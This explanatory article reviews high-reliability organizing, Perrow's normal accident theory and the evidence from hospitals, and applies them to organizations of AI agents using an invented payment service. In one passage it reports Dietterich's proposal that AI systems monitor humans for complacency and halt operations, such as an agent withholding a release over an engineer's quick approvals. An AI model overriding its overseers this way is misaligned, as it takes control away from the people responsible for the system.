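# Building high-reliability organizing practices into organizations of AI agents

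## What high-reliability organizing is, and the theory that disputes it

High-reliability organizing is a set of working practices that researchers first described in the 1980s. They observed these practices in high-reliability organizations, which have run hazardous operations for a long time with far fewer serious accidents than the hazards would suggest. Aircraft carriers, air traffic control and some nuclear power plants are the standard examples. An organization can have a clean record because of luck, or follow every practice and still have an accident. Much of the debate in the field is about how far the practices explain the safety record.

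A rival account, normal accident theory, holds that serious accidents will eventually happen in certain technologies no matter how well people work. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the theory in a 1984 book, and the research on high-reliability organizations was partly a reply to him. Computer scientists have since applied those organizations' practices to AI, most recently to groups of AI agents, which are programs that are built on language models, use tools, and act over many steps.

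### The Berkeley fieldwork

The research began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s with Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts. Karl Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. Roberts writes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that a series of disasters with organizational causes had caught their attention, including the 1981 walkway collapse at the Hyatt Regency hotel and the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. They decided to study organizations that had every opportunity to fail and had not, rather than study failures. They opened the project with a one-day workshop aboard the aircraft carrier USS Carl Vinson, where managers from three such organizations found that they faced much the same problems.

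Two of the three were the Navy's carriers and the federal air traffic control system. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) names the third as the grid management of Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility, but Roberts's later history names the same company's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The team had almost no literature from which to write a questionnaire, so they relied on long observation. They followed two carriers, under four captains, through training and across the Pacific.

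The Navy's carriers puzzled the researchers most, because a young and largely inexperienced crew launched and landed jets on a short, moving deck covered in fuel and live weapons. The utility and the air traffic controllers relied on long training, careful selection and stable teams, as common sense would suggest. On a carrier, half the officers left each year and nearly the whole crew changed about every forty months. About every eighteen months, the crew had to rebuild the ship's working routines from scratch.

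Rochlin and colleagues wanted to explain how aircraft carriers could have so few serious errors in work like landing aircraft. An aircraft lands by catching a cable stretched across the deck, and four engines below deck absorb the pull. Separate crews set each engine by hand for the weight of the incoming aircraft. An engine set too heavy can tear out the tailhook, and one set too light can let the aircraft roll off the end of the deck into the sea. By April 1987 the USS Enterprise had taken 250,000 landings, which required about a million engine settings, with no recorded setting error that led to the loss of an aircraft. For the whole fleet, the team put the rate of uncorrected errors with serious consequences at about one in a million settings. The Navy did not document errors that somebody caught and corrected, so this rate measures the reliability of the whole arrangement of people checking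 one another, not how often a sailor set an engine wrongly.

Their explanation was that the turnover helped. Because new people kept arriving, the ship never stopped training, and everyone but the most junior was teaching as well as learning. A stable crew with a fixed routine might have grown complacent. Continuity came from long-serving chief petty officers, from officers who had served on other carriers, and from staggered departures, which kept the crew from changing all at once. The manuals covered single tasks and rarely explained how the tasks fitted together, which people learned at sea. When the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's preparation period to save money, the researchers saw the risks to crew and equipment rise.

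These studies covered flight operations, not whole ships or the Navy. Roberts concedes that most research in the field starts with organizations the researchers already consider reliable, which limits what it can show about causes.

### The five principles

In their 1999 paper *Organizing for High Reliability*, Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld reviewed the earlier case studies and condensed them into five habits. They argued that together these habits produce organizational mindfulness, which is a group's sustained attention to small failures, detail and unexpected events, and its capacity to act on what it notices. The carrier study is twelve years older than the list, but it has a good example of each habit.

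Preoccupation with failure means treating every mistake as information about the system. This includes near-misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, because of a safeguard or luck. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, adds that such organizations take a period with few problems as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. The Navy's written procedures come from this habit. Rochlin and colleagues call them "the book of historical errors" because they mostly forbid what has gone badly before and give little guidance on the best way to do the job.

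Reluctance to simplify means refusing to settle on the first convenient explanation of an event. It depends on having people who see the event differently. On the carriers, young officers came aboard with new ideas and old chiefs argued for tradition and experience, so even standard operating procedures came under repeated scrutiny. The researchers admit that this could cause confusion.

An organization shows sensitivity to operations when some of its people always know what the system is actually doing, as opposed to what the plan assumed. During a landing on an aircraft carrier, nearly everyone involved talks on several voice channels at once. The talk sounds like noise to an outsider, but experienced sailors monitor it for anything that departs from the expected pattern, while hardly listening to the content. As many as a dozen people around the ship may be following the arresting-gear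 settings this way.

Commitment to resilience means preparing for the errors that prevention misses by learning to contain them, recover from them and improvise. Most officers on a carrier can do several jobs besides their own. Each task done in the Combat Direction Center, where the crew directs the ship in combat, has a backup on the carrier or elsewhere in the battle group, although no second room on the ship duplicates the whole center. The Navy also tries to run units below capacity so that one can take over another's work without being overwhelmed.

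The last principle is deference to expertise, which the three authors called "under-specification of structures" in 1999. It means that authority should follow knowledge of the problem rather than rank. The famous example is the flight deck, where the lowest-ranking sailor has the authority and the obligation to suspend flight operations immediately, without asking anyone. Superiors may criticize his judgment afterwards, but they do not punish him for being wrong.

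The principle covers two powers that a designer has reason to keep separate. Stop authority is a member's power to halt an operation without asking permission first. Decision migration is the temporary passing of authority to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. Stopping a launch does not give a sailor the authority to decide what happens next. According to Roberts's summary of the early findings, decisions migrate in emergencies and when the tempo is high, while routine work stays hierarchical.

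Any of these practices can lapse quickly. The submarine USS Greeneville struck a Japanese fishing boat in part because the sonar operator and the flight control technician did not question their commanding officer's actions, although their job descriptions required them to. A duty in a job description is therefore not proof that people carry it out. APSF (2003), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, reports that the submarine's culture went from high reliability to low in a matter of hours. Such lapses also explain why many researchers prefer the verb "organizing" to the noun "organization." Weick, whom Roberts quotes, complained that the label "high-reliability organization" had become a sort of honor, after which people felt free to move on to other things.

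### Normal accident theory

Perrow's theory came out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to his encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, four things failed there: three that had failed before and a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have coped with any one of these failures alone, but together they produced instrument readings that were correct yet misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and over half the core melted. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow as concluding that "The system caused the accident, not the operators". He also credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest of the core. A high-reliability theorist could fairly cite that detail as support, since the principle of reluctance to simplify involves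 seeking fresh perspectives.

The theory depends on two variables, interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that are unplanned and not immediately comprehensible. Perrow's signs of this include subsystems that connect to one another, feedback loops, a component on which several others depend, and operators who have to infer the system's state from indirect information. The opposite is a linear system, where people can follow the effects of a failure. A system is tightly coupled if one step follows another quickly, with little slack, buffer or chance to substitute. AHRQ PSNet, the patient-safety site of a US health agency, describes a tightly coupled process as one that has to finish within a certain period once it starts. According to the site, many health care organizations are complex, but only hospitals are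 also tightly coupled.

Perrow crosses the two variables in a chart, here with one system in each cell.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

When part of a dam gives way, everyone understands what is happening, but nobody can isolate the failure. On an assembly line, a fault in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but it can find a substitute for an absent teacher and retract a bad decision. Only the nuclear plant's cell combines the two properties. Small failures there combine in a way that no designer foresaw, and they spread before the operators can work out what is happening. Perrow calls the result a system accident, and he calls it "normal" because it belongs to the system, however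 rarely it occurs.

Perrow's claim is narrower than its reputation suggests. He counts Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill as avoidable, because designers, managers and workers made large mistakes. He also thinks people could prevent ordinary component failures, which are vastly more common than system accidents. So even on his account, good practice could prevent many accidents. The dispute is over system accidents, which would happen even if everyone worked well. Perrow argues that if a system prone to them could kill hundreds of people at once, society should abandon it, scale it back sharply or redesign it.

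Redesign can work, because a system's position on Perrow's chart of coupling and complexity can change. Rules for keeping aircraft apart loosened the coupling of air traffic control, and the Berkeley team noted that controllers' five-mile spacing erred broadly on the side of safety. But Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that adding warnings and safety devices makes a system more complex and may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Perrow also doubts that one organization can be both centralized enough to handle tight coupling and decentralized enough to handle complexity.

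Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, set the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using formerly classified archives on American nuclear weapons. According to Robertson's review of the book, his cases include the Cuban missile crisis, the early-warning organization NORAD and the crash of a B-52 bomber at Thule. Perrow's entry reports that Sagan found high-reliability theory wanting. In a conference abstract, *Limits of safety*, Sagan gives three reasons why safety efforts in such organizations are limited. Extra safety devices in a complex system often hide a shared weakness that can disable several of them together. Tight coupling lets one failure cause the next. Members of an organization also have parochial interests that hinder learning from accidents and near-accidents. This last reason was largely new, since Perrow had concentrated on the structure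 of the technology and Sagan added people's interest in avoiding scrutiny. The first reason directly challenges the Berkeley findings, because the researchers there had counted redundancy among the main causes of the carriers' success.

### An agent organization

An agent organization is several AI agents with different roles that communicate and work toward a common goal, with or without humans. For example, six agents and one human might maintain a payment service, the software shops use to charge customers' cards.

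A request comes in, perhaps to stop the service from overloading a slow bank. The orchestrator divides the task among three coding agents and assembles the results. A reviewer agent reads the assembled change, runs the tests and either approves it or sends it back. A deployment agent releases approved changes to the live service, watches the error rate and can undo a release. If the agents cannot settle a problem, an alert goes to the on-call engineer at any hour. Each agent has a role specification, which consists of the written instructions, permissions and tools that define its job. For example, only the deployment agent has permission to change the live service.

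This organization is invented, but its arrangement is familiar. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, describe systems in which an orchestrator assigns work to agents that plan, retrieve and verify.

On Perrow's chart, the payment organization has both loosely and tightly coupled work. Writing and reviewing code is loosely coupled, because a change can wait until tomorrow and if one coding agent gets it wrong, another can start again. Charging cards is tightly coupled, because the money moves within seconds and refunding thousands of customers takes much longer than charging them. The deployment agent works at the boundary between the two, so a mistake that was easy to fix before deployment can become hard to reverse afterward.

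The interactions are complex on both sides of that line. Suppose that one coding agent, to reduce the load on the slow bank, lengthens the wait before the service retries a failed charge from one minute to ten. Another, to save memory, cuts how long the service keeps records of completed charges from an hour to five minutes. The third, to reduce noisy alerts, mutes the one for duplicate charges. Each change is reasonable and passes its tests, none of which runs for ten minutes. Then the bank completes a charge, but its confirmation goes missing. The service retries ten minutes later. By then it has deleted its record of the charge, so the customer pays twice and no alert goes out. This is a small system accident in Perrow's sense. If all six agents run on the same language model, they also depend on one shared component, and a blind spot in it could affect both the agent that makes a mistake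 and the reviewer that should catch it.

Organizations of AI agents face a version of the Berkeley puzzle too. An agent may begin each task with only its role specification and whatever messages and stored notes the system supplies, which is a more complete turnover than any ship's. The Navy coped with turnover by relying on long-serving chiefs and a large stock of unwritten knowledge. A new agent organization has neither unless someone builds a substitute.

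### How the idea reached AI

Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, connected high-reliability organizing to AI in a short 2018 note. He started from the premise that every AI system is deployed by some human organization. Where errors could be catastrophic, he argued, the humans and the AI must together function as a high-reliability organization. The AI should monitor its own behavior, the human team and the surroundings for anomalies, meaning observations that do not fit what the organization expected, whether or not harm follows. It should combine diverse models so that no single model's error goes unchecked, and it should assess its own competence and that of its human colleagues well enough to send each problem to the right person.

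Dietterich also concluded from the theory that people should not deploy AI where the organization around it cannot achieve high reliability. His example was face recognition. Across 15 deployments at public events, the police in South Wales had caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, so 91.3% of the alarms were false. Dietterich thought a police force could tolerate that rate if humans checked every alarm and kept vetting the list of warrants. But an officer using the same technology in a body camera, face to face with someone who may be armed, has no time to check an alarm, so the organization cannot catch the error.

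Dietterich's boldest suggestion was that AI systems should monitor the humans for overconfidence, complacency and reduced attention, and should have the power to halt operations when they detect these problems. In the payment service, an agent might hold back a release because the on-call engineer approved each of her last forty alerts within two seconds. Humans usually supervise AI systems rather than the reverse, and Dietterich does not discuss how often such a system would misjudge the people it monitored.

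In his version, humans are still half of the organization, whereas Xian and colleagues apply the five principles to the agents themselves and sketch how a group of coding agents might put each one into effect. They present this as one possible implementation and warn that an agent system cannot simply copy the structure of a human organization, partly because language-model agents do not keep consistently to their assigned roles over long exchanges. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that its own design already embodies all five principles, but supports this with only one line for each. It also equates deference to expertise with taking a consensus of several agents' outputs. The two differ, because a consensus on a flight deck would overrule a sailor who was the only one to have seen a loose bolt.

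Other recent work focuses on the humans who work with AI. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) urges organizations that deploy AI to make near-misses easy to report and to protect the people who escalate them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) turns the principles into rules for researchers, such as specific documentation and adversarial testing. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common accuracy score for classifiers, draws on systems safety, an engineering discipline that traces accidents to combinations of causes across a whole system. It argues that many approaches to AI safety confuse safety with making the product work better, and so push the responsibility onto front-line developers or users. In the payment service, for example, better coding agents would make fewer mistakes, but the customer could still pay twice, because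 none of the three changes was a mistake on its own.

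## How strong the evidence is that these practices prevent accidents

Most of the evidence for high-reliability organizing is descriptive, and researchers have not shown that the practices prevent rare catastrophes. Several hospital studies link them to fewer ordinary errors, such as falls and wrong doses, but most of these studies are correlational, so they cannot show that the practices reduced the errors. The largest comparison found no difference in the most serious harm.

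### Selection on success

The Berkeley researchers chose organizations they already thought safe and described how those organizations worked. They did not compare them with similar organizations that had suffered accidents, or test whether introducing a practice made accidents rarer. *What do we really know about HROs*, a short review written for companies, points out that even the judgment that these organizations ran "nearly error free" was the researchers' own.

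Social scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, because the researcher picks cases by the outcome she wants to explain. For example, suppose that 200 organizations do equally dangerous work, that each has a 5% chance of a serious accident every year, and that none of their habits affects that chance. After twenty years, about 72 will have had no accident, by luck alone (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). A researcher who visits only those 72 may notice that they all hold a daily briefing and credit it with their record, unaware that the other 128 hold the same briefing.

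Luck is a poor explanation for some of the Berkeley evidence, such as the USS Enterprise's million arresting-gear settings without a recorded loss. If the settings were independent, a run that long makes a true loss rate above about three in a million unlikely. The carriers were therefore doing something right, but the observations don't show what, because constant training, crews who checked one another, well-designed gear and the option of waving an aircraft off could each have produced the same record.

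The practices also may not work elsewhere. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the Berkeley sites were unusually favorable. Air traffic control was loosely coupled by design, with the sky divided into sectors that hardly interact. La Porte himself wrote, with Paula Consolini, that people in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". The equipment changed slowly, with only a few major changes to carriers in about 75 years. The researchers watched the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather without major consequences.

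An agent organization has few of these advantages. Nobody has near-complete technical knowledge of a language model, and a developer may replace the model within months. A carrier's crew changed gradually, but if all six agents in the payment service run on one model, an upgrade changes all of them at once. The carriers showed that an organization can absorb new people while its technology stays much the same, but they provide little evidence about absorbing new technology.

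### Which organizations count as highly reliable

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial accidents, objected in 2007 that the field had no workable definition of a high-reliability organization. Roberts had proposed a definition in 1990, under which an organization qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, show that this test excludes very few organizations. In most hazardous work a failure is conceivable every second, so an organization with one fatal accident a day would still pass, because it did not fail in the other 86,399 seconds. They prefer to compare accident rates for a particular activity over the same operating time. By that standard, they write, carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other high-risk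 activities.

Rochlin had given a different answer in 1993, arguing that these organizations stand out for how well they manage a risky technology, whatever their accident count. This definition is fairer to aircraft carriers, since landing a jet on a ship is much harder than landing it on a runway. But it also weakens the evidence, because if organizations qualify by managing risk in a certain way, their being in the group can't show that doing so prevents accidents. A builder can avoid this problem by dropping the "high-reliability" label and tracking a rate, such as duplicate charges per million payments.

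### Reliability without safety

Leveson, an MIT engineer and a leading figure in systems safety, and colleagues object that high-reliability theory treats reliability and safety as one property. In engineering, reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over time and under given conditions, while safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can produce its chemicals very reliably while poisoning people who live nearby. A plant that never opens is safe but unreliable, because it produces nothing.

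Accidents can also happen when every component is reliable. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander during its descent. The landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded, which was normal and expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals would mean the spacecraft had landed, so the onboard software treated them that way and shut down the engines too early. The legs, software and engines all met their specifications, but the designers had failed to account for how the legs and the software would interact.

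A defender could answer that the Berkeley team was measuring safety, whatever they called it, since their arresting-gear figure counted only errors with serious consequences. Some of the five habits could also help prevent accidents like the Mars one, because a crew that watches for any departure from the expected pattern may notice an interaction that no specification covers. This answers much of the complaint about the theory.

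The distinction between reliability and safety still matters for AI agents, because most tests of agents measure reliability. A good benchmark score is a property of the model, as *Unsafe at any AUC* points out, and it does not establish that the system around the model is safe.

### Near-misses in the nuclear arsenal

American nuclear weapons operations looked very safe from outside, but their record is short for judging an event as rare as an accidental detonation. Leveson and colleagues wrote in 2009 that no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than sixty years. Even if the chance of a detonation had been a steady 5% a year, there would still have been about a one in twenty-two chance of going sixty years without one.

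Sagan looked for close calls. In the Thule crash of January 1968, for example, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs came down on the sea ice off Greenland. The bombs' conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion.

Leveson and colleagues note that people can read Sagan's whole collection of near-misses as evidence of either luck or good design. A normal accident theorist sees how close the country came to disaster, while a high-reliability theorist sees a robust system. On Thule, the latter could add that engineers design such bombs so that an accidental blast of the conventional explosives does not start a nuclear one. Choosing between the two readings would require knowing how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail, which a list of near-misses does not show. Sagan did, however, undermine the assumption that an organization with a clean record has been operating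 without dangerous errors.

In a 1994 exchange with Perrow, La Porte and Rochlin defended the Berkeley work as an account of how some organizations achieve unusual reliability, and denied that it promised an end to accidents. A recollection in *Organizing for Reliability* similarly describes the organizations as nearly error free only "in the best cases". This is a reasonable defense of the researchers, but it is less help to someone deciding whether to copy the practices, because almost any accident would be consistent with such a modest claim.

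The evidence for Perrow's theory also has problems. His chart puts aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet commercial aircraft have a very low accident rate. Mining sits relatively low on the chart but has historically been very dangerous. Perrow conceded that he might have judged some systems' coupling partly from how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular. The evidence therefore doesn't establish either that good practices work or that they must eventually fail.

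### Tests in hospitals

Most of the later evidence comes from hospitals, which adopted the practices deliberately and count their errors. The US Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which provides health care to military veterans, piloted its program in 2016 and has since extended it to 170 medical centers, according to *Frontline Supervisor Perspectives on Enabling High Reliability and Fostering a Just Culture*.

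The research on these practices in healthcare is thin. *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eleven studies, selected from 3,305 records found by searching three databases for work published since 2016. It did not grade the studies' quality. It reports that another review, *Examining the impact of implementing high-reliability organization principles on patient safety outcomes* (Fricke, Galligan and colleagues, 2025), included only two studies. An earlier review, *Implementing high-reliability organization principles into practice* (Veazie, Peterson and Bourne, 2022), found that adoption was associated with better outcomes, but rated the level of evidence as low and called for studies with control groups.

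Several studies rely on questionnaires. In 2007 Timothy Vogus and Sutcliffe published the safety organizing scale, a set of questions for nurses about the habits of organizational mindfulness in their own units. A 2023 study of 224 pediatric nurses used the scale and found that nurses who rated their workplace higher were more willing to report safety events, but this doesn't show that fewer injuries occurred.

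Vogus and Iacobucci (2016), in *Creating highly reliable health care*, came closer to measuring harm. They surveyed 1,685 nurses about work practices, such as giving front-line staff a way to recommend changes, and compared the answers with records of errors. Greater use of these practices was associated with fewer medication errors (a model coefficient of −0.11) and fewer patient falls (−0.39). These coefficients are not percentages, and the result is correlational. A unit with a good manager and enough staff might have both the practices and fewer falls, without one causing the other.

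Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, compared children's hospitals by how fully they had adopted the practices, using a model that grades leadership, safety culture and process improvement. The analysis included 25 of the 95 hospitals invited. The overall score had no significant association with serious harm. Its odds ratio was 0.91, where 1 means no relation, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 to 1.05, which is consistent with a moderate benefit or none. Safety culture alone was associated with less harm, with an odds ratio of 0.63 and an interval from 0.42 to 0.95. But the team tested three components and a total, and if four independent scores had no relation to harm, at least one would still appear significant about 19% of the time.

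The results are more encouraging when hospitals are followed over time. A 2017 study by Lyren and colleagues, summarized by Morales and colleagues, tracked 32 children's hospitals in the same network from 2012 to 2015, while the hospitals trained their staff in the principles. Serious safety events fell by 32%, from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient-days. Eight of nine common complications of hospital care, such as infections and pressure ulcers, fell by 9% to 71%. The study had no comparison hospitals, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

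The VHA's pilot did compare its results with the rest of the VHA. *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* (Sculli, Pendley-Louis and colleagues, 2022) describes three years at the Truman medical center, which introduced ten measures, including daily walk-arounds by leaders, training in root cause analysis and simulation exercises for teams. Death and complication rates improved relative to the VHA as a whole. Reports of low-harm events rose from 241 to 382 per 10,000 patients, and potentially serious events fell from about 104 to 42. The rate of events that caused serious harm did not change. The drop was in near-misses, although Morales and colleagues discuss the pilot as if serious events had fallen. Nobody can tell which of the ten measures helped, because a single hospital introduced them all together.

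The largest test is the VHA's wider program. *Implementation of a High-Reliability Organization Framework* (Sawyer, Thiyarajan and colleagues, 2024) followed 139 facilities from 2019 to 2023 and compared the 18 that started first with the other 121. The early starters improved more on some survey measures, including openness about errors (up 4.95 points, against 3.25 for the others), and reported more events and close calls. Serious safety events did not differ between the groups. Less serious adverse events rose slightly among the early starters and fell among the others. The comparison is limited because the other 121 facilities began the same program in 2020 or 2021, so the later years compare an early start with a late one.

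Morales and colleagues suggest that adverse events rose because staff became better at detecting and reporting them. In a hypothetical hospital, true errors could fall from 100 a month to 70 while the share that staff report doubles from 30% to 60%. Reported errors would then rise from 30 to 42, even though patients were safer. But the same explanation could be offered for a program that did nothing or made things worse.

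Farup (2015), in *Are measurements of patient safety culture and adverse events valid and reliable?*, surveyed 185 staff in two Norwegian hospital departments and had 272 patient records searched for signs of harm, which gave a count of adverse events that did not depend on reports. The department with the lower safety-culture score had fewer adverse events. Two departments are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is a good reason not to treat a culture survey as proof of safety.

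The practices have shown no clear benefit for staff injuries either. *Exploring the impact of high reliability organization implementation* (2025), another correlational study, compared 124 VHA facilities and found no significant link between the program and injuries from lifting and moving patients.

### Ranking the practices

The table orders the practices by the evidence each has of its own, strongest first. All of it comes from human organizations.

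| Practice | Best evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Giving front-line members a way to recommend changes | Fewer medication errors and falls (Vogus and Iacobucci) | Correlational; measured together with related work practices |
| A shared safety culture | Less serious harm in 25 children's hospitals (Randall and colleagues) | Correlational, and possibly chance |
| Reporting errors and near-misses | Programs raised reporting (Sculli and colleagues; Sawyer and colleagues) | Comparison groups, but no fall in serious harm |
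| Root cause analysis, leaders' walk-arounds, team training | Lower death and complication rates at one hospital (Sculli and colleagues) | Comparison with other hospitals, but all measures introduced together |
| Stop authority, decision migration, reluctance to simplify, members who can do one another's jobs | Carriers and similar sites | Description only |

None of the eleven hospital studies tests any practice in the last row separately, but this gap in the research doesn't show that the practices are useless. Stop authority has an obvious mechanism, and it has little downside where stopping is safe, as it usually is when the payment service's reviewer holds back a release. A builder could therefore reasonably adopt it early. Decision migration takes more work to build and can go wrong in more ways, so the lack of evidence should weigh more heavily against it.

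Some hazards can be controlled without these practices. Leveson and colleagues argue that the most effective safety measures, and usually the cheapest, use design to remove a hazard or make it much less likely. In the payment service, each charge could carry a permanent identifier, and the bank could refuse to process the same identifier twice. Then a late retry could not charge the customer again, even if all six agents missed the problem.

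## Choosing how much central authority a fast agent organization needs

When no design change removes a hazard, a builder must decide how much control over it to give a central agent or human. A sensible division is to centralize decisions about what each agent may do, how fast it may do it and when everything stops, and to leave most other decisions to the agents doing the work. In a fast organization, slowing down irreversible actions usually protects more than adding a supervisor.

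### Perrow's dilemma

Perrow argued that tight coupling and complexity require opposite kinds of authority. In a tightly coupled system, people have no time to discuss a failure, so everyone must carry out a planned response immediately and exactly. This requires central control and obedience, as at a dam.

Interactive complexity calls for local discretion because nobody at the center can plan the right response to an interaction that nobody foresaw. The people closest to the trouble notice odd details first, and they need freedom to investigate and to depart from a procedure that doesn't fit. A university can run this way because it has time. An assembly line is neither interactively complex nor short of time, so it can run under central or local control.

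A nuclear plant has both tight coupling and complex interactions, so its operators must follow orders at once but also depart from them when the orders are wrong. Perrow concluded that no single organizational structure can support both behaviors. The payment service has the same problem when a bad release starts charging customers twice. Every agent should stop on a central order, but the double charges come from an interaction among three separate changes. The agent most likely to discover this is one that leaves its assigned task and compares the retry delay with how long the service keeps its records.

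Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) describe the dilemma differently in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, writing that centralizing an organization makes it less complex but more tightly coupled, and that decentralizing it does the reverse. In their account, the choice of structure changes the hazard itself. This fits agents well, because adding an orchestrator can leave every other agent waiting on it.

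### Weick's reply, and what happens to it with agents

Weick argued in 1987 that a shared culture can let an organization be centralized and decentralized at once. Culture centralizes the goals, priorities and assumptions behind decisions, and leaves the decisions themselves to whoever is on the spot. A sailor can halt a launch without orders because he and his captain already agree about what is dangerous. Williams and Yampolskiy accept this explanation of how high-reliability organizations manage to do both.

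Even among humans, shared premises may not last. Williams and Yampolskiy describe "practical drift," in which local practice slowly departs from written procedure as people find quicker ways to work. The drift does little harm while there is slack, but if an emergency forces everyone to coordinate closely, they discover that they no longer work from the same assumptions.

Agents acquire common premises far more easily than an aircraft carrier's crew does. Six agents running on one model start with the same trained habits, and a builder can add a sentence to all six role specifications in a minute.

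But a mistake in the premises spreads just as easily. Suppose the new sentence tells the agents to treat any charge without a bank confirmation as failed. The coding agents will write retries that charge some customers twice, and the reviewer, which has the same instruction, will approve them. A carrier's culture also included old chiefs who argued with young officers, but copies of one model may not argue with each other. According to the position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), groups of larger models reached near-total agreement and corrected almost none of their errors, while smaller models kept more independence. Such correlated errors also limit how much extra checkers can help.

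The best argument that the dilemma is milder for agents is that a builder can separate obedience from judgment. A person the Navy has drilled to obey may hesitate to improvise. But ordinary software outside the model can enforce an agent's permissions, refusing a forbidden action whatever the agent has concluded. The agent then doesn't need a habit of obedience, and the builder can give it wide discretion over everything else. Pausing an agent also has few drawbacks, since it doesn't get bored or lose its skills while it waits.

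The best argument that the dilemma is worse for agents is that they can act faster than any human can follow, which tightens the coupling, and that nobody understands the models well enough to predict how they will interact. A central agent may not help much either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs of Magentic-One, a system whose orchestrator keeps a ledger of the team's progress. In 41% of the runs, some part of the system detected the fault, largely because the ledger flagged agents that were stuck in loops, but no effective response followed. In 90% of the runs, the agents had evidence that contradicted the error and did not use it.

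The optimistic case is stronger where the builder controls the tools through which agents act, because the builder can use those tools to enforce limits and delays. It is weakest where agents act on something outside the organization that moves at its own pace, such as a financial market.

### How errors spread under central coordination

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the largest comparison of agent structures so far. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and structure on six benchmarks, with the same tools and a matched computing budget. In the independent structure, agents worked alone and a final step pasted their answers together without comparing them. In the centralized structure, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results. In the decentralized structure, agents debated one another. The hybrid structure combined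 an orchestrator with direct messages between agents.

The study's best-known result is that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized ones only 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the text the agents produced while working, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many answers were wrong. The failure rates below, calculated from the study's average success rates, differ much less.

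| Structure | Error amplification (extra work) | Tasks failed | Coordination failures | Extra turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | none possible | 0% |
| Independent | 17.2 | 63.0% | 0% | 58% |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 52.3% | 3.2% | 263% |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 53.7% | 1.8% | 285% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 54.8% | 12.4% | 515% |

A single agent failed more than half the tasks, so no team could have failed 17 times as many. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives a looser limit that holds whatever the single agent's failure rate. If agents work on separate subtasks and their errors are independent, the team's chance of failure is at most the number of agents times one agent's chance. Kim and colleagues used no more than four agents in their main experiments, so under those assumptions a team could fail at most four times as often as a single agent. They also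 found that error amplification did not significantly predict performance once they accounted for other features of coordination (p = 0.658).

The results support checking agents' work before combining it, but they are weak evidence for central authority. Decentralized agents, which checked one another, failed slightly fewer tasks than centralized ones. The hybrid structure, which comes closest to combining the two things Perrow thought incompatible, had by far the most coordination failures, although one implementation isn't enough to show whether he was right. The effect of central coordination also depended on the task. It raised the average score by 80.8% on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, and cut it by 50.3% on a planning game in which each step depends on the last.

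No other researchers appear to have repeated the error measurements. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested a related claim from the study, that adding agents helps only when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time. They ran about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations. In the team version, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent operated the database and a third advised on company policy. The agent team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other, and it did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database.

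The failure looks like a small case of Perrow's dilemma. The orchestrator gave orders without seeing the technical descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent, which had those descriptions, could not veto an order. About three quarters of the orders to change the database were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi prepared a corrected version but did not run it on the full set, so their result is stronger evidence against this design than against orchestrators in general.

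An orchestrator can catch a worker's error, but it can also spread its own. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modeled a false claim as an infection that moves from agent to agent, and found that groups were especially vulnerable to errors at a hub. In their model, an agent that holds the claim passes it to each agent that reads its messages with probability β, and an agent that holds the claim drops it with probability δ. While few agents hold the claim, it spreads if

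βρ > δ,

where ρ, the spectral radius of the network, reflects how densely the agents read one another. In a group where everyone reads everyone else, ρ is the number of agents minus one.

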